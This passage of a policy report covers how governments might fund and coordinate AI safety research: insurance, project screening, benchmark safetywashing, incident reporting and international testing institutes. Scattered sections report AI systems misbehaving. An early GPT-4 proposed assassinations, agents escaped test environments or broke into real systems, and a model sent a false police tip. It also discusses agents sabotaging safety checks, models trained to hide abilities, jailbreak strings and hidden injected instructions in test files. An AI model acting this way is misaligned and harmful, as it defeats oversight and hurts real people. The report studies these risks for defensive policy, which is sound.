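A flat levy takes the same percentage from careful and careless companies. Compulsory insurance could charge the careless ones more and put some of the money into research. Trout's later article (2025) recommends that a few frontier developers carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. The law would bar insurers from excluding the worst risks and developers from using insurers they own outright.

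Information that insurers gave Trout suggests that annual premiums for a few hundred million dollars of cover might be 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. But insurers would probably refuse to offer much more than $500 million of cover. Trout therefore proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, and threatening to make the insurance industry provide joint cover if they do not.

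A mutual would have good reasons to pay for research. When several insurers compete and one discovers a safety method, its rivals may offer cheaper policies to the customers it has made safer. A single insurer keeps those customers and benefits whenever any of them avoids an accident. American nuclear operators have a mutual of this kind. It accepts only members of the industry's safety body, whose inspections affect what each operator pays. This suggests that insurance can support safety, but the nuclear industry had a mature technology and a strong regulator.

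The liability rules matter as much as the insurance. If courts make developers pay only when they fall below normal industry practice, a single insurer could reduce its claims by keeping those standards low, and might oppose research that would raise them. Trout favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Even under strict liability, an insurer would mostly study the systems its customers already use.

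Trout's 2024 proposal would make the government the insurer, because private companies could never cover the largest disasters. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used and the estimated risk. A regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves, would provide the risk estimates. With a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions, this makes honesty their best strategy.

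Developers would still want to understate the danger. Trout suggests ignoring a company's answers when setting that company's fee and making sure that most respondents are independent. The fees would help pay for research through quadratic funding. If AI killed everyone, no government could pay compensation, so for that risk the scheme would in effect be a tax on danger. Its value would depend on whether the survey could measure the danger, and Trout accepts that both the survey method and quadratic funding need more testing. A government could try the survey without charging fees before using the answers to set a tax.

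### Which form suits which problem

| Form | Problem it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Directed programme | A clear technical goal that needs several teams, such as detecting hidden triggers | Depends on one manager's judgement |
| New public laboratory | Long-term work that combines different skills, such as AI and biology | Slow to set up, and sponsors may gain influence |
| Computing grant | Capable teams that cannot afford large experiments | Does not pay for staff or open up companies' models |
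| Quadratic matching | Shared tools that several developers need | Collusion and fake contributors |
| Prize | A result that judges can check, such as repairing software flaws | Encourages entrants to aim at the test |
| Promise to buy | A product close to working, such as a pathogen sensor | Needs an exact specification in advance |
| Required company spending | Research that needs a developer's own models and staff | Companies can relabel existing work |
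| Levy on companies | Steady funding for independent research | Does not reward careful companies |
| Compulsory insurance | Reducing known dangers in systems already in use | Rare disasters are hard to price |

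## Choosing projects that do not add to the danger

Some research meant to make AI safer can make it more dangerous, so governments need to choose projects carefully, whichever form of funding they use. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe how this can happen and what funders can do about it. They consider alignment research extremely valuable and expect that careful funders can avoid most of the harm.

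### How safety research can raise the risk

Capability spillover, in which safety research also makes AI more powerful, can happen by accident. In 2023, for example, a team that found a way for language models to handle longer texts said it could not have done so without ideas from interpretability research. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidents matter much, because so many people already work on making AI stronger. Spillover through sales is harder to dismiss, because a developer earns more from a model that follows instructions more reliably and can spend that money on training a stronger one.

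Published findings can also help attackers. In 2023 researchers released a method that automatically finds strings of text that make chatbots answer dangerous requests. Attackers could copy the method, but it also became a common way to test safeguards, so keeping it secret would have had a drawback too.

Research can make a system look safer than it is. In one early experiment, people trained a robot to grasp objects by approving what they saw on camera. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The public can be misled in a similar way. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, which drew attention to alignment without doing much harm. Guest and colleagues suggest that existing techniques could have made the chatbot behave better, but that this might have left people too confident about stronger models.

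Even research that partly succeeds can do harm. Suppose a company would gain £10 billion by releasing a model and lose £20 billion in a disaster. Society as a whole, including the company, would gain £30 billion from the release and lose £1 trillion in a disaster.

| Chance of disaster | Company's expected gain | Does it release the model? | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | –£2bn | No | Nothing |
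| 10% | £8bn | Yes | –£70bn |
| 1% | £9.8bn | Yes | £20bn |

Research that cuts the chance from 60% to 10% leaves society £70 billion worse off, because the company releases a model it would otherwise have withheld. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". A regulator with the power to block the release could remove it, but a funder can't do so by choosing better projects.

Better alignment also makes a model more useful to whoever controls it, including a dictator. Here too, the main remedies, such as protecting models from theft, lie outside grant-making.

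Finally, people who learn about the danger may join the race to build stronger systems. Concern about large-scale risks was part of the reason for founding OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Training programmes could have a similar effect on a smaller scale, since someone who can run safety experiments on large models has skills that any AI company wants. A funder could require these programmes to report where their graduates work three years later and whether they work on safety.

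### The dispute over human feedback

To train a model from human feedback, developers ask people to compare its answers. A second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017, partly as a foundation for more ambitious methods such as debate.

Training with human feedback can make a model more helpful or more cautious, depending on what people reward. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible. When an outside tester posed as an opponent of AI, that early version suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI then used human feedback again to make the model less harmful.

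In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defends research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and debates it with critics. He argues that others would have developed the technique anyway, and that training on good example conversations would have worked almost as well. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it let the public talk directly to a model whose abilities they had underestimated.

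One critic replied that training on human feedback made ChatGPT a viable product. ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the critic estimated that it drew about $10 billion into AI. The critic later pointed to Bing, which was too erratic to sell and seemed to have been released without this training, though that was an outsider's guess.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first appeared. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have increased AI investment by 2% to 5%, and guessed that its release had brought very powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to 16 weeks. Neither estimate reflects the critic's larger worry, that more companies had joined the race and would make regulation harder.

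Christiano admits that he expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, and that he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have left research on human feedback to others for some years without delaying these methods much, although nobody can test this. When a technique has obvious commercial value, a public funder should ask what safety research it would make possible and whether that research could start soon.

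### Whether safety tests measure safety

A funder also needs to know whether a project has made AI safer or just more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests with scores) measure this difference. The paper uses its title term to mean presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety.

The researchers first gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine the results into one ability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' rankings on this score and on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to look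 less safe.

| What the benchmark tests | Name | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Hard science questions, used to study how people could supervise stronger AI | GPQA | 78% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
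| Resisting tricks that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | –31% |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | –50% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | –67% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | WMDP | –88% |

The average correlation among the ordinary ability tests was 67.5%, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table look much like ability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to general ability.

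The formula used to measure results can matter as much as the subject of the research. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. The correlation for a measure of calibration error alone was 20.1%. An applicant who used the Brier score to compare different models could report "better calibration" after just switching to a stronger model.

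A safety property's high correlation with general capabilities suggests that the next generation of models will improve on that property without a grant. The property can still be important. A hospital, for example, needs truthful answers whatever makes a model truthful. The correlations also compare different models, so they don't show whether a technique makes a given model safer. Researchers can test that by applying the technique to one model and leaving everything else unchanged. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop running such controlled tests once a benchmark becomes popular.

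The correlations come from models available by mid-2024 and may be quite different for 2026 models. But later evidence supports the warning that some safety properties get worse as models improve. In AISI's study of monitoring, for instance, newer models escaped from a weak test environment unnoticed more often than older ones.

Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing, because researchers may describe ability research as safety research to attract money. A funder can ask applicants to subtract from any safety gain the part that comes from greater general ability. Suppose a safety score usually rises by 0.8 points for each point of general ability. If a new method raises ability by five points and safety by six, four of the six points would be expected from the rise in ability, and only the other two should count as a safety improvement.

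### What happened in biodefence

The United States quickly expanded research on biological weapons after anthrax spores sent by post killed five people in 2001. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's infectious disease institute, said in *A race for new therapies, diagnostics, vaccines* that the institute had spent between $50 million and $75 million on biodefence in 2000 and 2001. The president's budget for 2003 raised the total to $1.7 billion. The institute's *Ebright QAs*, a set of answers about the programme, put the new money that year at about $1.5 billion and said that funding had since stayed at that level.

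More research meant more laboratories and more people with access to dangerous biological agents. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, gives figures for the main federal register. Comparable data begin only in 2004, so the figures miss the first years of growth.

| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| People approved for access to listed agents | 8,335 | 10,365 |
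| Registered laboratories at the second-highest safety level | 415 | 1,362 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| Oversight budget | $14.2m | $12.1m |

The number of these laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 to 49. None of the 12 federal agencies that GAO surveyed was responsible for tracking all high-containment laboratories, so nobody could say whether the country had too many.

In 2008 the FBI alleged that a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory had carried out the anthrax attacks alone. The case shows that a research programme can give an attacker both materials and skills. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* also raised this danger. The scientist had access before the expansion, so the case is not evidence that the new money caused an attack.

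Tighter security also had drawbacks. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reports that the number of anthrax papers per $1 million of funding fell from 17 to three after the new rules, and the number of Ebola papers from 14 to six. The number for a germ not covered by the rules also fell, from 26 to 17, so security cannot explain the whole decline. The sudden growth in funding may also have contributed, since new laboratories cost a lot before they produce any results.

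Early controls mostly governed who could hold dangerous germs. As *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* recounts, the debate after 2001 widened to include the findings themselves. It intensified in 2011, when two teams with American funding altered bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work would help countries recognise a coming pandemic, while critics feared an accident or a copycat. A government advisory board first asked the teams to leave out important details, then accepted revised papers, which the journals published in 2012. The viruses already existed when the argument over these experiments began, so officials could only decide what to publish.

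The government later required extra review before it funded such work, but the rule depended on whether researchers could have "reasonably anticipated" a dangerous result. GAO found that the health department had set no standard for interpreting those words, so reviewers could treat similar proposals differently. In June 2025 the National Institutes of Health suspended funding for such dangerous experiments until a new policy was ready. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the department still did not consistently explain how it weighed risks against benefits, or reveal how many projects were involved. A funder of AI research could avoid some of these problems by defining precisely what triggers a review and checking proposals before work begins.

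### A screening procedure

Guest and colleagues recommend asking how far a project would reduce risk, how far it might increase it, and whether the funder could limit the increase. A funder could turn this into more specific questions for each shortlisted applicant:

- What harm would the project prevent, and how?
- Would an AI company pay for it anyway?
- Could the results make models more capable or help an attacker?
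- Would the measure of success improve if the team simply used a stronger model?
- What might people wrongly believe if the project succeeded only in part?

An outside expert should then try to find the most harmful use of the results. A programme like the Alignment Project could fit this into the weeks its researchers spend with each shortlisted team. Most projects would need no further checks. For the rest, the funder should release money and access in stages, starting with small models and harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and check the results of each stage before continuing.

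Publication should be the default. If a project has triggered a closer check, the team should send its paper to a small panel that includes at least one scientist from outside the funding body. The panel would have 30 days to clear the paper, ask the team to remove details, or delay publication to give developers time to fix a flaw. If the panel missed the deadline, the team could publish.

The contract should also list the conditions for stopping the work. Suitable conditions include a security breach, an AI agent acting outside its test environment, and an unexpected jump in a dangerous ability. Researchers should agree to these conditions at the start, because accepting a limit is much harder after two years of work.

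### Two invented proposals

Suppose a university team asks for £600,000 to train small models to fail tests of abilities they have, and then to build detectors that identify such models. This addresses a real danger, and companies have reasons to avoid publishing such work. Customers have no use for a model that fails on purpose, so the work has little commercial spillover. But the training method could help a developer deceive a regulator, and a detector that works on small models might give false confidence about large ones.

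The funder should support the project with conditions. The team could train models to hide a harmless ability, such as solving chess puzzles. The first £200,000 would pay for a detector, and the rest would follow only if the detector worked on models that another team had trained in secret. The team could publish the detector immediately but hold back the full training method for 90 days while other testers prepared. If the method defeated every known detector, the team would pause and alert the government's evaluators.

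Suppose a start-up asks for £2 million to build an AI agent that runs safety experiments. The start-up promises to double the share of experiments the agent can finish without help. The same agent could also run experiments to make AI more powerful, and the start-up would need to sell it to survive. AI companies already spend heavily on such agents, and the start-up could meet much of its target by switching to a newer model.

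The start-up could fairly reply that safety researchers will need AI help to keep up, but they can buy that help from existing companies. The funder should turn down the proposal and could offer £300,000 for a different study, on how often experts miss mistakes in AI-written safety research. The results would be useful whichever company builds the best agent.

### What screening costs

Screening uses the time of people who are already scarce. If a careful check takes two days, checking all 800 applications to a programme the size of the Alignment Project would take 1,600 working days, compared with about 200 for the 101 shortlisted.

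Review will also raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 projects are dangerous, and reviewers catch 80% of them but also flag 10% of the harmless ones. They would flag 16 dangerous projects and 98 harmless ones, so about 86% of the flags would be wrong. A flag should therefore lead to a conversation with the team, not an automatic rejection. Reviewers who are afraid of blame may still turn down unusual projects, including some of the best.

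Delaying publication can be dangerous. AISI found that open models matched the cyber abilities of closed ones within four to seven months. If a panel held back a new defence for 90 days, defenders could lose around half of their time to prepare. Findings that mainly help defenders should go through a faster review, or skip it.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some sensitive findings only with people who work on safeguards, but they warn that this will often be the wrong choice because other scientists could not check the work or build on it. If three laboratories rely on a secret detector that doesn't work, all three may release dangerous models in the belief that they are safe. Classified government testing carries the same risk. A funder that restricts a finding should pay a separate team to repeat the experiment, disclose publicly that the finding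 exists, and set a date when the restriction ends unless the panel renews it.

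## Coordinating companies, agencies and researchers within one country

A careful funder can stop its own grants from doing harm, but most of a country's safety research is done by companies, universities and agencies it doesn't fund. They may repeat one another's failed experiments, test models in ways that produce results nobody can compare, or each leave an awkward question to someone else. Coordination can reduce these problems, and it often costs much less than new research.

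Suppose an AI agent sabotages its own safety checks once in 50,000 tasks, and six companies with similar models each examine 10,000 tasks. Each company has about an 18% chance of seeing the failure. If they share what they find, each has about a 70% chance of learning about it without running more tests. The gain is smaller if the models differ so much that one model's failures reveal little about another's.

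### A national list of priorities

A government can start by publishing the questions it most wants answered. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, lists such questions for the United States. They cover three subjects: how to understand and test abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow, how to protect AI hardware and model weights from theft and tampering, and how to prepare for large numbers of interacting AI agents, a subject that companies tend to neglect.

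The White House science office and the National Science Foundation would write these subjects into the national AI research plan, and every agency that funds AI research would explain what it could contribute. The two bodies would also publish a survey of progress each year. Kraprayoon estimates that agencies could start by redirecting 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money.

The annual survey may be the most useful part, since a list written in 2025 would already need changes. But if a survey shows that nobody is working on a question, that doesn't oblige anyone to start. A government could give one official a modest budget to commission the missing research, and require that official to explain any gap that remains a year later.

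### An official assessment of the risk

Priorities should depend on which dangers are most serious, and American law already requires the government to study this. Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate an assessment of threats to human civilisation. They must work with senior officials from 16 other parts of government, including NASA and the Treasury. In their report, they must estimate how likely each threat is, where feasible, and explain what research would improve the estimates.

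In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND study for the department, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined AI alongside asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They estimated that an asteroid big enough to devastate the whole planet strikes about once every 10 million years. They gave no figure for AI, calling the likelihood "deeply uncertain", and found little evidence or rigorous modelling. They listed ways to prevent an AI catastrophe but marked response and recovery as "not applicable" because nobody knew what form it would take.

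Declining to invent a probability was reasonable, but officials can prepare for a disaster without one. Hospitals need backup power whether an AI agent or a storm cuts off the electricity. Willis and colleagues themselves called for a larger, coordinated federal research programme to reduce the uncertainty.

The timetable is a bigger problem. The first report to Congress was due in December 2023, and the law requires another only every ten years. That is frequent enough for supervolcanoes, but the 2024 study already predates nearly all the AI incidents and tests that an official would now want to consider, so the AI chapter needs an update every year.

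### Sharing between rival companies

AI companies know the most about how their own models fail. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share some of this knowledge. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Companies may use what they receive only for safety and security.

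In its first year, the members exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum reports that this led to real improvements but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how much the companies share. The agreement covers flaws, threats and dangerous abilities. An alignment method that didn't work is not obviously any of these, so two companies could still spend months on the same failed experiment.

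Competition law limits how far rival companies can cooperate. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm to competition. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that much safety work would probably pass this test, but that uncertainty alone can deter cautious company lawyers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, though the companies could also have wanted to protect trade secrets.

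The antitrust uncertainty grew in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress its members had been wary of even discussing how to detect adversarial distillation, and had not discussed how to stop it. In adversarial distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's stronger model without permission.

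A bill introduced in July 2026 by members of both parties would protect companies that share information about listed dangers, including biological weapons and the loss of human oversight. It would also let them agree to delay a model. A company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce those dangers, and notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. People who helped develop the proposal wrote the Just Security article, but they make a strong point about the alternative of issuing new guidelines. Guidelines would show how federal agencies read the law but would not stop customers or states from suing.

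Customers have since sued, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google coordinated to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). By then the companies were seeking a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

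Much of this dispute is about whether companies may jointly delay their models, which research rarely requires. One company can warn another about a jailbreak without harming customers, but an agreement to hold back their next models would leave customers with less, and the companies may welcome the reduced pressure to compete. Congress could therefore protect the exchange of test results, failed methods and incident data without settling the argument about joint delays. When a delay is necessary, a public authority can order it and defend the decision in court, so the companies don't have to agree on one among themselves.

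### Access for outside researchers

Researchers outside the companies can test any model sold to the public, but terms of service often forbid attempts to defeat safeguards, and a company may close the account of someone who tries. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not prevent a company from suing, and it may not cover a scientist who studies whether a model deceives people, because deception is not a security flaw in the usual sense.

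*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws. Companies would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and an independent body, such as a university, could decide who qualifies so that companies could not favour friendly critics. A government could turn these promises into law. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, the law could, for example, require researchers to avoid harming real people or systems and to give the company time to fix a flaw before they publish it.

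Legal protection does not give researchers access to unreleased models, which even AISI tests only with the companies' consent. Kraprayoon proposes a consortium led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Companies would contribute access and computing, and in return publicly funded researchers would work on problems that the companies face. The companies would keep the commercial rights to the results. These terms should attract members, but they would also steer the research towards problems that companies already want to solve. To obtain findings that a company would rather not see, a government needs the power to require access for researchers it has vetted, perhaps on the company's own computers so that the model never leaves them.

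### Reporting and investigating incidents

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes ongoing voluntary sharing from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority after something has gone wrong. It wants reportable incidents defined narrowly, because too many trivial reports could hide the serious ones. It also warns that companies will share less if each warning to a rival triggers a legal duty to report. Both points are sensible, but the Forum represents companies that would have to do the reporting.

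Definitions can also be too narrow. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during cyber evaluations. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic found that the models never tried to hide what they had done. Companies could probably keep such events secret without breaking this law, even though other developers need these warnings.

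Aviation has separate systems for reporting mistakes and investigating accidents. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, and they usually escape a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes the causes, but cannot write rules or issue fines. For AI, CAISI could collect reports of near misses in confidence and publish the patterns without naming companies. Serious incidents would go to an investigator with the power to demand records, so that a company could not choose which dates to open to scrutiny. OpenAI made that choice when it invited METR and Redwood in.

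### The coordination gap

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and include little about how different organisations should respond together when prevention fails. The policies specify when a company must add safeguards or withhold a model, but a rival, a cloud provider or a power company cannot learn from them what that company would do next. These organisations may therefore have their first serious conversation during the crisis. No company has much reason to fix this alone, because preparedness is a public good.

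Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as an AI model copying itself to outside computers. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and the participants would rehearse them. Participants with good plans could get access to public computing or government contracts, and a company that ignored its plan could forfeit a bond.

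Events in 2026 support much of this argument. Within a few weeks that summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real targets during cyber evaluations. Each had to work out its own response, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations only after that. A shared plan for agents that reach the internet could have prompted everyone to check their test environments after the first incident.

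But a registry would have missed some of what went wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents in Anthropic's review came from evaluations built by one outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mengesha's list of organisations that would file plans leaves out testing contractors, so the partner might not have had a plan.

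A plan also can't help until somebody notices the problem. In July a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Live monitoring and a requirement to notify the victim would have helped more than a filed plan.

Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file impressive plans they could not carry out, giving everyone a false sense of safety. Rehearsals are the best protection against this. A government could begin with one scenario and a few willing organisations, and expand the registry only if the first exercise exposed problems that the participants then fixed.

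### The case against one plan

Any central plan can be wrong. A national agenda written in 2014 might have followed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in largely ignoring deep learning. Private donors made some of the same mistakes, but a national plan can spread them to universities and companies that would otherwise have tried something else.

It is risky for every laboratory to rely on the same test. If that test misses 10% of dangerous behaviours, every laboratory misses the same 10%. Three tests that each miss 10% would together miss only 0.1% if their errors were independent. Real tests share many assumptions, so the gain from using several is smaller, but it can still be large. Governments do better to standardise how laboratories record their results, require a few common tests for comparison, and let researchers choose the other tests.

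Shared plans can also give the companies that help write them an advantage over competitors. Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption for AI safety but thought official guidance would be useful. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) that the current legal uncertainty may also hurt small developers, because they cannot afford a legal review of every collaboration. The firm invests in such companies and wants legal protection to depend partly on market power.

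Supporters of coordination are right that information that applies to everyone should be shared, such as a flaw in widely used software or a mistake that connects a test to the internet, because nobody benefits from discovering these problems separately and delay can be dangerous. On questions that nobody knows how to answer, including most of alignment, the critics are right, and a country should fund rival approaches and reserve part of its budget for proposals outside the official list.

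The critics are also right to distrust any scheme that only the largest companies can join. SpaceXAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and neither does any start-up, although a dangerous model could come from either. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers. A government that gives such a group legal protection could require it to admit any developer that can keep the information secure, and to charge a fee that small companies can afford.

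## Coordinating research between countries

Cooperation is harder between countries than within one, because no court or legislature can order two governments to share what they know. The potential gain is also larger, since a country that bears only a few per cent of the loss from a catastrophe will fund too little research on its own. Governments have so far created a network of institutes, commissioned a common report on the science and held several rounds of talks. They have not built a joint laboratory, although people have been proposing one for years.

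### The network of institutes

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. It grew out of a statement that governments had signed in Seoul that May. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become founding members, and Kenya became the last founding member instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). China has never been a member.

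The launch came with just over $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices, and very little of this was for research on catastrophic risk. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) shows that the total included only one year of South Korea's four-year commitment. Another $3.8 million of it came from USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration closed the following year.

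The network's main work has been three joint tests. In the first, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model for academic knowledge, a tendency to invent facts, and command of several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which examined whether results depend on the language of the test (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

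The third exercise tested AI agents. Britain led a strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of private information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's strand. The institutes assembled 158 tasks in English, translated them into eight other languages and gave them to two models. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and a model passed only if it refused. Others were innocent, but a file the model had to open contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A model failed if it obeyed the instruction or refused to do the innocent part.

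Two more models judged the results, and people then checked how often they disagreed with these AI judges. An institute that cannot read every record needs to know the rate of disagreement before it relies on such a judge. Seah and colleagues cared more about the method than the scores. They used simulated tools so the agents could not do real damage. AISI's accident in July 2026 later showed that this precaution was sensible.

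The United States is not listed as a participant in this exercise, but it attended the July 2025 meeting where the network published the first results, according to the Australian government.

In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States had been the first chair. Two months later, NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for high-quality measurement. Safety is absent from both the new name and the new aims, though the members can still study dangerous abilities as part of their measurement work.

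The network's members finished their first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers the automated evaluation of language models. It gives outside evaluators guidance on choosing tests, keeping settings and scoring comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper records, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network plans to focus particularly on agents next.

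Twenty months is a long time to spend on one guidance document, and agents caused the most serious incidents of that summer. But common methods can save a lot of work. If ten institutes each test a new model for the same five dangers, they will run 50 tests. If they divide the tests and have a second institute repeat each one, they need only ten. An institute will accept this arrangement only if it trusts the others' methods, and the joint exercises are a way to build that trust.

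### A common account of the evidence

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, governments commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides staff to support the writers. About 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominate a panel that comments on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report decide its content.

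The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments more control. Their representatives approve its most important documents line by line, although any change must be consistent with the underlying science. Ho and colleagues suggest that an AI body could copy this if legitimacy were its top priority. A government that has approved every sentence will find it harder to dismiss the conclusions. However, approval takes time. The IPCC also works from a mature science, and one recent assessment drew on 14,000 papers. Research on advanced AI is much less developed, which gives politicians more room to argue for the conclusions they prefer.

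Bengio's team published an interim version of the International AI Safety Report in May 2024, a full edition in January 2025, two short updates that autumn and a second full edition in February 2026. The United States backed the first full edition but declined to back the second. The writers review existing research rather than run experiments. Their report gives officials in different countries the same description of the evidence, including where experts disagree, so that negotiators can spend less time arguing about basic facts. The evidence changes quickly, so short updates may be as useful to a minister as the full report. Five months after the latest edition, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

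The *Singapore Consensus* sets out priorities for AI safety research. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025 of more than 100 people from companies, universities and public institutes, including researchers from the United States and China. The participants sorted the priorities into three groups: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. They also looked for subjects on which competitors would gain by sharing, as rival aircraft makers share safety information. The list came with no funding, so its effect depends on whether national funders use it. But a research council that wants to avoid duplicating foreign work can at least start from priorities that Chinese and American scientists have both endorsed.

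### What the United States and China agreed

China and the United States have the most capable AI companies, and their leaders met three times in 2026. After the May summit in Beijing, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the countries had just held what it calls their first AI dialogue, even as Donald Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Officials had met once before, in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. According to China's account of the September talks, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

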